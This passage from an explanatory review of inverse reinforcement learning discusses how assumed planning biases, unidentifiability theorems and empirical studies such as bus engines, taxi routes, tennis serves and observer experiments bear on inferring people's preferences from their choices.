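A simulated driver merging into traffic gave the same result. There were four candidate utility functions, so a random guess had a 25% chance of picking the true one. The table shows how well a modeller who knew the planning horizon could do.

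| Driver's planning horizon | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 25% |

A driver who planned seven steps ahead always merged between the other two cars, so the modeller learned almost nothing about the driver's preferences. With shorter horizons, a driver who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake.

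When the modeller instead assumed softmax choice, inference was often worse than ignoring the data. This mistake reduced accuracy far more than switching from one correctly modelled bias to another did. Inference can be worse than the prior because the modeller can become confident in something false. Suppose the modeller at the corner considers only two possibilities, that the café is better by 4.5 or that the donuts are better by 0.5, and starts with even odds. After ten visits by the hyperbolic planner, the modeller's odds against the true possibility are typically about two billion to one.

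Fortunately, a rough model of the right bias was often enough. Chan and colleagues found that a modeller who knew the type of bias but not its strength usually did better than one who assumed softmax. So did a modeller who confused a short horizon with heavy discounting. The café map agrees. If the modeller knows that the donuts are worth 5.5 and assumes a naive hyperbolic planner, the inferred utility of the café is 5(1 + k):

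| Assumed k | Inferred utility of the café | Better meal, according to the modeller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | Donuts |
| 0.2 | 6 | Café |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | Café |
| 1 (correct) | 10 | Café |
| 2 | 15 | Café |

Any k above 0.1 gives the right answer about which meal is better. But the same table applies to the person who doesn't discount, slightly prefers donuts and makes the same choices at the corner, and for them only the first row is right. A modeller who assumes a bias the person doesn't have can get their preferences backwards just as badly as one who overlooks a real bias.

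### Long plans and missing information

Small errors in the planner matter more when a person acts for a long time towards a distant goal. Suppose someone puts money aside every week for 99 weeks and buys a piano in week 100. In one model, the person simply enjoys saving, so each week of saving has a probability of 99% and the purchase has a probability of 1%. A second model has the right goal but a planner slightly more erratic than the person, so each of the 100 choices has a probability of 94%. The full sequence of choices has a probability of 0.0037 under the wrong goal and 0.0021 under the right one. A method that selects the model that best predicts the choices would therefore pick the wrong goal, and would predict that the person will happily go on saving if the piano is sold to somebody else.

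The mismatch can also come from what the record of choices leaves out. If the café is closed half the time and the person can see this from the corner, they will buy donuts on nearly all the days it is closed and walk on to the café when it is open. A modeller whose data don't include the closures sees the person buy donuts about half the time and infers that they like the two meals almost equally.

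*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in settings such as healthcare, where a doctor's decisions can look worse than they were because the doctor noticed things that never reached the patient's file. Its method searches for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions look optimal. A small change suggests that missing information could explain an apparent mistake, but it can't prove that the doctor had that information.

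### Assuming less about the person

A modeller who doesn't trust any particular planner can make a weaker assumption and accept a less precise answer. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume only a limit on how much value each person loses by not following the best policy. (This is Kihyun Kim, not the Kim whose model infers planning depths.) The limit for person i is εᵢ, and the method keeps every utility function U for which

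value of the best policy under U − value of person i's policy under U ≤ εᵢ

holds for everybody. The answer is a set of utility functions instead of a single estimate. The method doesn't need to know why people fall short of the best policy.

At the corner, the hyperbolic planner loses an average of 0.62 × 4.5 = 2.8 per visit compared with always going to the café. If the modeller knows only that the loss is at most 3, the café could be better by up to 4.8, or the donuts by up to 7.9. This range includes the true difference but doesn't settle which meal is better. Adding a second person with the same preferences, who goes to the café 90% of the time and loses at most 0.5, reduces the donuts' maximum advantage to 0.56 but leaves the café's at 4.8.

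Kim and colleagues prove that adding people never enlarges the set of possible utility functions. They also give two conditions under which the truly best policy is at least nearly optimal for every utility function left in the set. The first is that some mixture of the observed policies comes close to the best policy and the stated limits on people's losses are small. The second, which can hold even if nobody is nearly optimal, is that every seriously wrong utility function is ruled out by somebody's behaviour. This requires that person's actual loss to be close to their stated limit, so a very generous limit is safe but excludes few utility functions.

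Kim and colleagues compare the new method with two standard methods for combining the behaviour of imperfect people. One gives each person their own α, and the other relies on a ranking of the people from best to worst. They construct cases in which the error of both standard methods stays at a fixed size while the new method's error shrinks towards zero. In the standard methods, frequent behaviour can outweigh good behaviour. The new method also did better in tests on a small grid and on fine-tuning a language model.

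The method can exclude the true preferences if the assumed limits on the planner's losses are wrong. If the modeller believes that the hyperbolic planner loses at most 1 per visit, the café can be better by at most 1.6, so the set excludes the true value of 4.5. But to know how much somebody loses by eating donuts, the modeller must already know a good deal about what they want. The method is therefore better suited to cases with an independent measure of performance, such as workers with known error rates, than to private tastes.

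Even if the modeller assumes the correct limits on a person's planning, the person's preferences remain somewhat ambiguous. A utility function that assigns the same number to everything makes every policy equally good, so it is consistent with any behaviour. The modeller therefore needs another rule for choosing among the utility functions that fit the behaviour.

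## Can the planner and the utility function be learned together?

If assuming the wrong planner leads a modeller to infer the wrong preferences, the natural remedy is to infer the planner from the choices as well. Evans and colleagues did this for three types of discounter, and Jacob and colleagues did it for search budgets, but both groups decided in advance which planners to consider. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that without such a restriction, a modeller can learn nothing about the utility function from choices alone.

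In their proof, the modeller knows the environment and what the person would do in every state, so further observation would add nothing. The person always does the same thing in the same state, an assumption that keeps the proof simple. Any planner and utility function that together produce this policy count as an explanation of it.

### Five explanations for one donut

Suppose a person on the café map takes the main street and buys a donut at the corner. Every row of this table explains that behaviour perfectly. A "greedy" planner considers only immediate utility.

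| Planner | Utility function | Better meal for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic maximiser (naive, k = 1) | Donuts 5.5, café 10 | Café |
| Hyperbolic minimiser (naive, k = 1) | Donuts −5.5, café −10 | Donuts |
| Greedy maximiser | Main street 1, donuts 1, all else 0 | Donuts |
| Greedy minimiser | Main street −1, donuts −1, all else 0 | Café |
| Fixed routine: main street, then donuts | 0 for everything | Neither |

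The hyperbolic maximiser is the naive planner without noise. The hyperbolic minimiser has the opposite utilities but picks the worst option, so the two changes cancel out. Under the greedy maximiser, the person wants to do exactly what they do, while under the greedy minimiser, they hate doing it but always pick what they hate. The fixed routine ignores the utility function, so any other numbers would fit as well as the zeros, which proves that choices place no limit on the utility function.

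A longer record of behaviour doesn't help. In an earlier example, ordering the café's food in advance was strong evidence of hyperbolic discounting, but only because the modeller was comparing three candidates. The greedy maximiser would place the order too if placing it also had a utility of 1.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues to show how badly this could turn out for someone trying to help. Whatever the helper does, under some utility function the loss is at least half the largest possible loss. If U measures the value of each outcome, the helper's loss under U is the best possible value minus the value achieved, and the loss under −U is the value achieved minus the worst possible value. These two losses add up to the gap between best and worst, so at least one of them is half the gap or more. A helper who knows nothing about the person's tastes therefore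 can't guarantee a better result than choosing the meal by tossing a coin.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

The greedy planners and the fixed routine look like cheating. Scientists usually reject such explanations with Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that writes out a description of something. They prove that these three explanations are always close to the simplest possible. For the greedy maximiser, the argument goes like this:

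1. Take the shortest program that writes out some planner and utility function that fit the person's policy.
2. Add a line that applies the planner to the utility function. The program can now compute the policy.
3. Add a line that gives a utility of 1 to whatever action the policy picks and 0 to every other action, and another that describes the greedy maximiser.

This adds only a few lines, however complicated the person is. Similar additions produce the greedy minimiser and the fixed routine, so no explanation of the person can be much shorter than these.

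The hyperbolic minimiser is even harder to dismiss, because replacing "max" with "min" in a program and reversing the signs of the utilities hardly changes the program's length. An explanation in which the person wants exactly the opposite is therefore about as simple as the sensible one.

The proof depends on the programming language. In some languages, the single character "0" could stand for the sensible explanation while every other explanation takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as applying a planner to a utility function, take only short programs. This seems fair, but small differences in program length can still matter. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so ten extra bits reduce it about a thousandfold. The prior could therefore strongly favour one explanation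 because of an arbitrary feature of the language, and observing more choices could not correct this because all the explanations fit perfectly.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the greedy ones. It has to specify the size of every bias and separate the biases from the person's tastes. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that no one has found a simple method for separating preferences from mistakes, despite thousands of years of thinking about rationality.

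These arguments aren't conclusive. Human behaviour is so complicated that the shortest way to describe it may be to describe the process that produces it. If the brain contains something like a planner and something like utilities, the shortest program for a person's policy may already include both. The sensible explanation would then be about as short as any other, and might even be shorter than the greedy explanations, which need extra lines. But we still couldn't use Occam's razor to reject the explanation with the opposite utilities, so this part of the argument holds even if the conjecture is false.

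Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the fixed routine, because the routine takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Another proposal requires the planner and the utility function to be about equally complex. This excludes the greedy planners and the fixed routine, which put all the complexity into one of the two. However, a modeller could get around it by using the fixed routine in some states and the greedy maximiser in the rest.

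### Modest assumptions

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about preferences and rationality that don't come from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few will be enough for a modeller to infer the rest from data.

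The theorem doesn't rule out learning the planner and the utility function together. Suppose people usually get more of what they want than they would by acting at random. Over a lifetime of decisions, this assumption excludes both minimisers and the fixed routine. If we also assume that a meal has the same utility however the person comes to choose it, we exclude the greedy maximiser, who wants donuts at the corner and the café's food when ordering ahead.

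Such assumptions can mislead a modeller who applies them to too few decisions. On the café map alone, the hyperbolic maximiser gets the worse meal and does worse than someone who chooses at random, while the hyperbolic minimiser gets the better meal. A modeller who looked only at this map would therefore reject the sensible explanation and keep its opposite. The assumption works only when applied across many decisions, most of which don't involve temptation.

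Evidence about how a person makes decisions could also help. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same action. Someone who could see her reasoning might be able to tell which goal she has, provided they knew what each part of it represented, which is itself hard to work out in a human brain.

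### Impatience or poor foresight

The greedy explanations are too strange to be a practical concern, but Gabaix and Laibson (2017) describe a more plausible ambiguity in *Myopia and Discounting*. They show that a perfectly patient person whose forecasts of the future are noisy will behave, on average, like a hyperbolic discounter.

Suppose a meal t steps away has a true utility of u. The person imagines eating it and gets an impression s, which equals u plus random noise. The further away the meal is, the harder it is to imagine, so the variance of the noise is σ²t. From experience, the person also knows that the utility of meals like this one varies around an average μ with variance τ². Bayes' rule combines the two sources by weighting each in proportion to one over its variance. With normal distributions, the weight on the impression is

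D(t) = (1/σ²t) / (1/σ²t + 1/τ²) = 1/(1 + ct), where c = σ²/τ²

and the person's estimate is μ + D(t)(s − μ). Impressions are right on average, so if μ = 0, the average estimate is u/(1 + ct). This is hyperbolic discounting with c in place of k, even though the person cares about the future as much as the present.

At the corner of the café map with c = 1, the donuts are worth 5.5 and the café's food, one step away, seems to be worth 5 on average. If σ = 5 and the noise is drawn independently on each visit, the person buys donuts on 58% of visits. Like a naive hyperbolic planner, they change their minds, but they do so because their estimates get more accurate as they approach, not because they give in to temptation. They see no reason to take the side street to avoid the donuts, since they expect to be better informed at the corner. A detour to avoid temptation would therefore be evidence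 against this model, but a donut stop can't distinguish it from naive discounting.

The average μ gives another way to tell discounting from poor foresight. A discounter values every good thing less the further away it is, while someone with poor foresight sees distant things as closer to μ. If μ = 8 and c = 1, a poor meal with a utility of 2 seems worth 5 from one step away, and the café's food seems worth 9. This person would walk past the donuts. Poor foresight therefore resembles impatience only when the person expects less from the future than it will bring. Gabaix and Laibson think this is typical, because real events tend to be more extreme than people's prior expectations.

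Calling someone impatient can mean that their choices follow a discount curve, or that they care less about their future. The first doesn't imply the second. In an experiment that Gabaix and Laibson cite, monkeys acted as if they discounted rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but showed very little discounting when the task resembled foraging and had similar delays. It seems unlikely that their concern for the future changed with the task.

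The distinction affects what would help the person. If they really care less about later rewards, a helper should give weight to that, but if they can't picture those rewards clearly, better information should make them act more patiently. Gabaix and Laibson cite a 2015 study by Liebman and Luttmer in which older workers learned about the benefits of claiming Social Security later. A year later, the rate of early retirement had fallen by four percentage points. This is consistent with poor foresight but doesn't show that poor foresight explains all apparent impatience, and Gabaix and Laibson accept that real discounting and present bias also exist.

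### Learning the planner from examples

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) was an early test of learning the planner from data. The planner was a neural network that takes a map and its utilities and produces a policy. Training can adjust the network, the utilities or both until the policy matches the observed one. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way on similar maps, and then tried two further assumptions.

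One assumption was that the modeller already knows what the person wants in some tasks. The network learned how the person plans from 7,000 maps with known utilities, and the modeller then used it to infer the utilities on 1,000 other maps. The alternative assumption was that the person plans nearly perfectly. In that case, the network first learned to imitate a perfect planner, and training then adjusted both the network and the utilities to fit the person's choices.

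Shah and colleagues simulated six types of people: perfect planners, naive hyperbolic discounters, sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, people who looked only a few steps ahead, and people who were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would lead. They simulated each type with and without softmax noise. To score a method, they planned perfectly for the utilities it had inferred and measured how much of the maximum true utility this earned. The table averages the scores over the six types.

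| Method | People without noise | People with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes softmax choice | 75% | 85% |
| Network that learns from known utilities | 87% | 92% |
| Network that starts near perfect planning | 87% | 86% |
| Network with no such starting point | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planner in place of a network | 96% | 48% |

Both ways of learning the planner were more reliable than assuming a planner. But for people whose choices had no noise, the exact planner did better than any network, even though it didn't model their biases. Shah and colleagues concluded that using an inaccurate neural planner hurt more than learning the biases helped, but their results support this only for people without noise. For people with noisy choices, who are more realistic, learning the planner from known utilities worked far better than using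 the exact planner. A more accurate network would improve the learned planners further.

The network with no starting point is a practical example of what Armstrong and Mindermann proved. When the walls of the maps changed, it predicted 72% of a perfect planner's moves, compared with 64% for the network that started near perfect planning, but the utilities it inferred were almost useless. Choosing the model that best predicted behaviour would therefore have meant choosing the one that inferred the person's preferences least accurately.

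Learning from known utilities also assumes that biases carry over from one task to another. Someone may be impatient about donuts but patient about their pension. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

### When the goal is known

A professional tennis player who is serving almost certainly wants to win the service game, so a modeller can set the utility to 1 for winning and 0 for losing. Rawat and Rust explain that when the utility function is known, a modeller can infer a person's beliefs instead, provided the modeller also limits the form those beliefs can take.

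In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) applied this to ten pairings of top players, with 1,050 to 2,372 serves in each. A player can serve to the receiver's left, right or body. The beliefs are the probabilities that a serve in each direction will land in and that the server will then win the point. They can vary with the score and the directions of the two previous first serves.

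Anderson and colleagues considered servers who try to win the current serve, the current point or the whole game. The beliefs they inferred depended on which goal they assumed. The table shows how often the server would win the game if those beliefs were true.

| Server and receiver | Games actually won | Aims to win the serve | Aims to win the point | Plans the whole game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
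| Nadal to Federer | 79% | 81% | 81% | 64% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72% | 72% | 72% | 58% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 83% | 85% | 85% | 80% |

If Murray plans the whole game, he must be badly underestimating his chances against Djokovic, but if he thinks only about the current point, his beliefs about his overall chances are about right. The data don't clearly settle how far ahead players look. In four of the ten pairings, the best-fitting model was of a server who aims to win the point. In three it was of a server who aims to win the serve, and in one it was of a server who plans the whole game. In the other two, a flexible description of the serves with no planner fitted best.

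Anderson and colleagues conclude that players choose badly mainly because they have wrong beliefs about which serves work, not because they fail to look ahead. A player who knew the right probabilities would do almost as well by aiming to win each point as by planning the whole game. For Nadal serving to Djokovic, either approach would raise the share of games won from 71% to 92%, if Djokovic didn't adapt.

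This conclusion is open to dispute. Gauriot and colleagues studied nearly 500,000 serves and found that serves in different directions won equally often, which would leave servers little to gain by changing direction. Anderson and colleagues argue that such tests miss differences that depend on a player's recent serves. Their models also use a single set of probabilities to explain both where players serve and what happens next, so the actual results partly shape the inferred beliefs. And a player may sometimes make a weaker serve to stay unpredictable later in the match, but a utility of 1 for winning the current game doesn't account for that goal.

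### Decisions under uncertainty

Uncertainty can also make preferences easier to infer. Laidlaw and Russell's *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses one-off decisions, such as whether an emergency doctor treats a patient for a heart attack. Let m be the loss from treating someone who isn't having one and 1 − m the loss from failing to treat someone who is. If the probability of a heart attack is q, the expected loss is (1 − q)m from treating and q(1 − m) from not treating, so treating is better when q is greater than m.

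A modeller can therefore find m by looking for the probability at which the doctor starts to treat. Cases where the diagnosis is certain don't help, because every doctor who wants to make the right decision will handle them the same way. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 74 decisions are enough to estimate m to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If only a tenth as many cases fall near the doctor's threshold, the modeller needs about ten times as many decisions.

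The method can also handle some imperfect doctors. Suppose a doctor uses only blood pressure and heart rate. If the modeller knows this, they can recalculate each probability from those two measurements and look for the threshold as before. If they don't know which information the doctor ignores, they may still be able to infer both that and m from the doctor's decisions, under an extra technical condition. Laidlaw and Russell's guarantee then requires four times as many decisions, instead of twice as many, each time the modeller halves the permitted error.

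In place of the missing evidence about the planner, Laidlaw and Russell assume that the doctor makes the best use of whatever information they consider. Laidlaw and Russell also assume that a correct decision is always better than a mistake, which rules out a doctor who wants patients to die. If the modeller assumes only that the doctor's decisions are nearly optimal, even unlimited data don't determine m.

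As with the café that is sometimes closed, the modeller must also know what the person choosing believes the probabilities are. Otherwise, a doctor who consistently overestimates the risk will seem to worry more about missed heart attacks than they do.

### Asking the person

A modeller can also ask people what they want and combine their answers with the evidence from their choices. In the earlier example with four candidates, the probability that the person preferred the café was 0.60 after a donut purchase and an advance order. Suppose people who prefer the café say so 80% of the time, and people who prefer donuts say they prefer the café 20% of the time. If this person says they prefer the café, the probability rises to 0.86.

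This relies on an assumption about how people answer. An answer is also an action, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it. The greedy maximiser may enjoy saying "café". If everybody says "café" 80% of the time because it sounds healthier, the answer carries no information and the probability stays at 0.60.

There is evidence that answers can be unreliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which the order of the questions changed how people described their values, and in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Laidlaw and Russell warn that people may find it hard to judge options described in the abstract, and may choose differently once they have experienced them. Imperfect answers still help as long as people with different preferences tend to answer differently and the modeller knows roughly how differently. Measuring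 the difference requires some people whose preferences the modeller already knows, just as Shah and colleagues needed maps with known utilities.

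## How well do these models match real people's choices and judgements?

Nobody can observe a real person's utility function, so researchers have to test these models indirectly. Economists and engineers usually compare predicted choices with recorded ones. Cognitive scientists often show human observers someone's behaviour and check whether the model's inferences about what that person wants match the observers' judgements. A model can do well on both tests and still be wrong about the person's preferences.

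### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

Rust wanted to know whether Harold Zurcher looked ahead when deciding whether to replace a bus engine. Rust fitted two soft-Q planners to 8,156 monthly decisions about 104 buses. One has γ = 0.9999, so it takes into account the running costs a new engine will save over many years. The other has γ = 0 and considers only the current month, so, hidden shocks aside, it replaces an engine only when that month's saving exceeds the cost of the replacement. In the main version of both, running costs rise linearly with mileage, and Rust estimated the slope from Zurcher's choices.

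The recorded choices are about 600 times as probable under the forward-looking planner. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the buses had only 60 engine replacements in total, and a rule that always kept the old engine would have been right in more than 99% of months. The figure also comes from fitting newer and older buses together, although Rust's estimates indicate that Zurcher saw the two types as having different costs. When each type is modelled separately, the choices are 11 times as probable under the forward-looking planner for the newer buses (p = 0.029) and 6.5 times as probable for the older ones (p = 0.053).

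The comparison has at least held up in a replication. *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* (Ferrall, 2023) found an error in how the original analysis sorted mileage into bands in the months when an engine was replaced. Correcting it lowered the likelihood of both planners by nearly the same amount, so the p-values hardly changed.

More seriously, the result depends on the assumed cost function. If running costs follow a cubic curve instead of a straight line, the short-sighted planner fits the pooled data very slightly better. If costs can take any value at each mileage, the two planners fit equally well. This is an example of the general problem that choices alone can't reveal γ.

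Rust rejects the short-sighted explanation because it requires implausible costs. For the newer buses, monthly costs rise by a little under $4 for every 5,000 miles under the forward-looking planner. The short-sighted planner's estimates, converted into dollars in the same way, give an increase of about $126. A bus that had run 300,000 miles on one engine would cost about $7,500 a month more to run than a bus with a new engine, while replacing the engine costs $9,499. Under the forward-looking planner, the difference is $225 a month. Zurcher also told Rust that maintenance costs rise very slowly with mileage. Rust didn't have records of what the company spent on running each bus, which would have allowed a more direct check.

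Rust fitted and checked the model on the same records. For the older buses, it predicts an average of 287,892 miles at replacement, 12% more than the actual 257,336. A harder test would be to predict how replacements change when the price of an engine changes. Rust fitted both the forward-looking and the short-sighted planner to choices made at the actual price, so they predict the same number of replacements at that price. At other prices their predictions diverge, and the short-sighted planner responds much more strongly. The price had hardly varied, so the records can't show which prediction is right.

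For the newer buses, however, the previous month's decision helped to predict the current one even after accounting for mileage, which shouldn't happen if the hidden shocks are independent from month to month. Rust suspects that lasting differences between individual buses are responsible. He found no clear sign of this problem in the older buses.

Unusually, Rust asked the person being modelled, Zurcher, which of several curves best described how the chance of replacing an engine changed with mileage. Zurcher picked the curves that level off at 7 or 8% a month after 350,000 miles, which came from the forward-looking planner with simple cost functions. His answer is useful evidence because few buses ran that far on one engine, so the records contain little information about that part of the curve. However, Rust used the answer to choose between cost functions, so it isn't an independent test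 of the chosen model.

### Taxi drivers and map users

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) tested their method on taxi trips that they had not used to fit it. They recorded 25 drivers in Pittsburgh by GPS for 12 weeks, which gave about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy, inferred a utility function from a fifth of the rest, and kept the other 7,403 for testing.

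The map has more than 300,000 road segments. The utility function assigns negative weights to 22 features of a route, such as the miles of each type of road and the number of left turns, and is the same for every driver. Given the starting point and destination of each test trip, the models predicted the route.

| Model | Share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
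| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Optimal-Q planner, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Optimal-Q planner, route with the lowest inferred cost | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy (soft-Q) planner | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The best model correctly predicted 78.79% of the route distance, though Rawat and Rust describe this result as predicting nearly 80% of paths. On nearly half of the trips, the model got more than a tenth of the route wrong.

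Most of the accuracy comes from knowing the destination and assuming that drivers are in a hurry. The fastest route already matches 72.38% of the distance, and the inferred preferences eliminate about 23% of the remaining mismatch, an improvement that holds on new trips. Every other method in the table also models drivers as planners, so the comparison doesn't include one that copies drivers' habits without inferring a utility function. That kind of method predicted individual actions best in the road-crossing and highway games.

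The table also compares two softmax planners on real choices, which is rare. Suppose three routes are equally good, and two of them share their first stretch of road. The soft-Q planner takes each route a third of the time. The optimal-Q planner chooses between two equally likely options at the first junction and again where the shared road divides, so it takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. Its probabilities can change on the way back, even though the roads are the same, because the junctions come in a different order.

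The soft-Q planner did better on every measure, and gave the typical test route nearly three times the probability that the optimal-Q planner did. The comparison is imperfect because Ziebart and colleagues fitted the soft-Q planner using a limited set of reasonably good routes.

The inferred costs are useful for predicting taxi routes, but they may not reflect what the drivers care about. A passenger may ask for a particular route, and a driver may take a familiar one without considering alternatives. If such trips favour large roads, the method infers that drivers like large roads, even if they don't. Testing on held-back trips can't reveal this mistake, because the same requests and habits affect those trips too.

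Google has since applied the same approach on a far larger scale. Rawat and Rust describe a 2024 study in which Barnes and colleagues used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a utility function, with 360 million parameters, that represents how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Using this function to recommend routes improved route quality by 16–24% worldwide. This figure measures improvement, not the share of trips predicted correctly, so it isn't comparable with the 78.79% in Pittsburgh.

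The function has more than three parameters for every recorded trip, enough to represent individual roads as well as general tastes such as a dislike of hills. This detail helps with recommending routes on the existing network, but it makes the function harder to interpret as a description of people, because a low utility for one street might reflect many things, such as potholes or a sign that drivers misread.

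Barnes and colleagues also found that a finite planning horizon did at least as well as an infinite one. Beyond the horizon, their method switches to a planner that needs less computation and doesn't model random choices. The method therefore still takes the rest of the route into account, so the result isn't evidence that drivers look only a few turns ahead.

### Predicting the response to a change

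Testing a model on held-out trips from the same city and months as its training data shows whether it can predict behaviour under similar conditions. A field experiment can show whether it also predicts how people respond to a change, if the modeller fits the model to the control group and then predicts the treatment group's behaviour.

In 2006, the economists Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin tested such a model using a randomised trial in Mexico that paid poor families to keep their children in school. They modelled parents' decisions about schooling and about having more children, and fitted the model to the choices of control families, who received no payments. Those choices were still informative because sending a child to school meant giving up what the child could earn, and a payment for attendance in effect reduces that loss. Rawat and Rust report that the model accurately predicted how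 the treatment group's behaviour changed.

Lee, Sudhir and Wang used the same kind of test in 2026 for fiction published in episodes. In their model, a reader decides after each episode whether to continue, weighing the cost of access against the expected pleasure of the rest of the story. The state includes the text of the chapters, which a neural network converts into utilities. Readers can always stop, and Lee and colleagues set the utility of stopping to zero. This gives them the reference action they need to separate the pleasure of one episode from the value of continuing. Rawat and Rust report that the model, fitted to a control group, accurately predicted how a treatment group's behaviour changed.

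Lee and colleagues also simulated other ways of charging and found that a publisher would earn more by making weaker episodes free and charging for the most engaging ones, since free access helps readers get past the dull parts. This prediction needs its own trial before it can count as a success of the model.

These are the strictest predictive tests in the five studies, because the modeller did not use the treatment group's conditions to fit the model. But they compare the model's predictions only with what happened, not with a rival method's predictions. A simple forecast based on how families respond to children's wages might also have predicted school attendance well.

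A correct prediction also doesn't identify a single utility function. If utility is proportional to money, a subsidy works roughly like the rent in the flat example, where every utility function that fitted the old choices predicted the same response. The experiment can therefore reveal a mistake about how patient the parents are or how strongly they respond to money, but it can't distinguish between utility functions that differ only by potential shaping.

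### Watching aliens in a maze

The second kind of test uses people as observers. In the first of three experiments by Baker and colleagues, 16 people watched short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three goals marked A, B and C. The instructions described the dot as an intelligent alien heading for one of the goals. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

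In some mazes, a wall with a gap stood between the dot and the goals, and the shortest way to B was through the gap. When the dot went around the wall instead, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even if the dot's latest moves led equally well to both. When the wall had no gap, participants couldn't tell from the same detour whether the dot preferred A or B. An inverse planner makes the same distinction, because it compares the path with what the dot would have done if it had wanted B.

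In the second experiment, another 16 people saw longer paths and judged what the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw an alien reach the same place by one or more paths, some with an apparent detour. They then judged whether the alien would take a direct or indirect path from a new starting point.

Baker and colleagues compared the predictions of three inverse planners and a simple rule with the participants' average ratings. The table gives the correlations, which they cross-validated so that a model with more adjustable parameters would not score higher just by fitting noise.

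| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Final goal, possibly with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Rule: the goal it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

Inverse planning reaches a correlation of 0.97, but the simple rule reaches 0.96, so the high correlation alone is not strong support for inverse planning. In most of the animations, the dot's last move reveals the goal, so any sensible method infers it correctly. The difference comes mainly from a few mazes with a gap, where the last move is ambiguous and only the earlier part of the path is informative. Those cases, and the prediction of future paths, are better evidence for inverse planning than the overall correlations.

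No single model does well in all three experiments. The best fit also requires a different precision α in each: 2 in the first, 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third. Baker and colleagues suggest, among other reasons, that participants may have expected noisier behaviour in the second experiment because the instructions said scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go. People plausibly use different assumptions for different questions, but the results then support a family of models, with goals and noise adjusted to each task, rather than one fixed account of how people interpret actions.

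The ratings are also averages over a small number of people. If half of the participants were certain of A and the other half were certain of B, the average would match a model that gave A and B equal probability, even though no participant judged them equally likely.

### Beliefs and one-off choices

In the maze models, the alien always knows where the walls are. A 2017 study by Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues removed this assumption. Participants watched a hungry student walk around a campus looking for food trucks, one of which might be parked out of sight behind a building. They judged which food the student liked best and what the student had expected to find.

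Suppose the student walks past a visible truck, looks behind the building, sees a second truck there and goes back to the first. Observers tend to conclude that the student's favourite is a third truck, which isn't there that day. A model that can only assign preferences to the trucks on the map, or that assumes the student already knew where they all were, can't explain the walk this way.

Rawat and Rust explain that this model treats the student as a POMDP planner who may act on false beliefs. It matched the participants' judgements better than versions without false beliefs or without a penalty for walking, and better than a rule based only on the student's movements.

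Alan Jern, Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp tested a related idea in 2011 with one-off choices. Participants compared choices by how strongly each suggested that the person making it liked a particular item. An approach that inverted a model of choice accounted for these comparisons better than one that combined surface features of each choice, such as how many options the person had turned down. The result supports the view that observers consider why someone would choose an option. It isn't evidence about planning, because none of the choices affected a later one.

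### Explaining a walk to the donut store

People who watched the aliens had no reason to think about temptation. Evans and colleagues ran three experiments with their restaurant map to test whether people also take systematic biases into account.

In the first experiment, 120 people in two groups watched either the naive planner's walk, which ends in a donut store on the way to the vegetarian café, or the sophisticated planner's detour to the café. Participants had already seen two walks that suggested a preference for the café, and they knew that the walker knew the map. They rated four explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the naive planner's walk and avoiding temptation highest for the sophisticated planner's, above explanations such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk.

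Evans and colleagues had taken these explanations from the most common answers in a pilot study, so the idea of temptation came from participants. But the earlier walks made a preference for donuts less believable, and the description of the person ruled out ignorance. That left mainly temptation, noise or a change of mood to explain the donut stop.

The second experiment removed this help. Thirty-one people explained the first walk and 40 explained the second, in their own words and without seeing earlier walks or knowing what the person knew. They now mentioned preferences and false beliefs more often than temptation. One participant suggested that the person didn't know about a closer branch of the donut store, and another that the person had set out for the noodle shop and found it closed.

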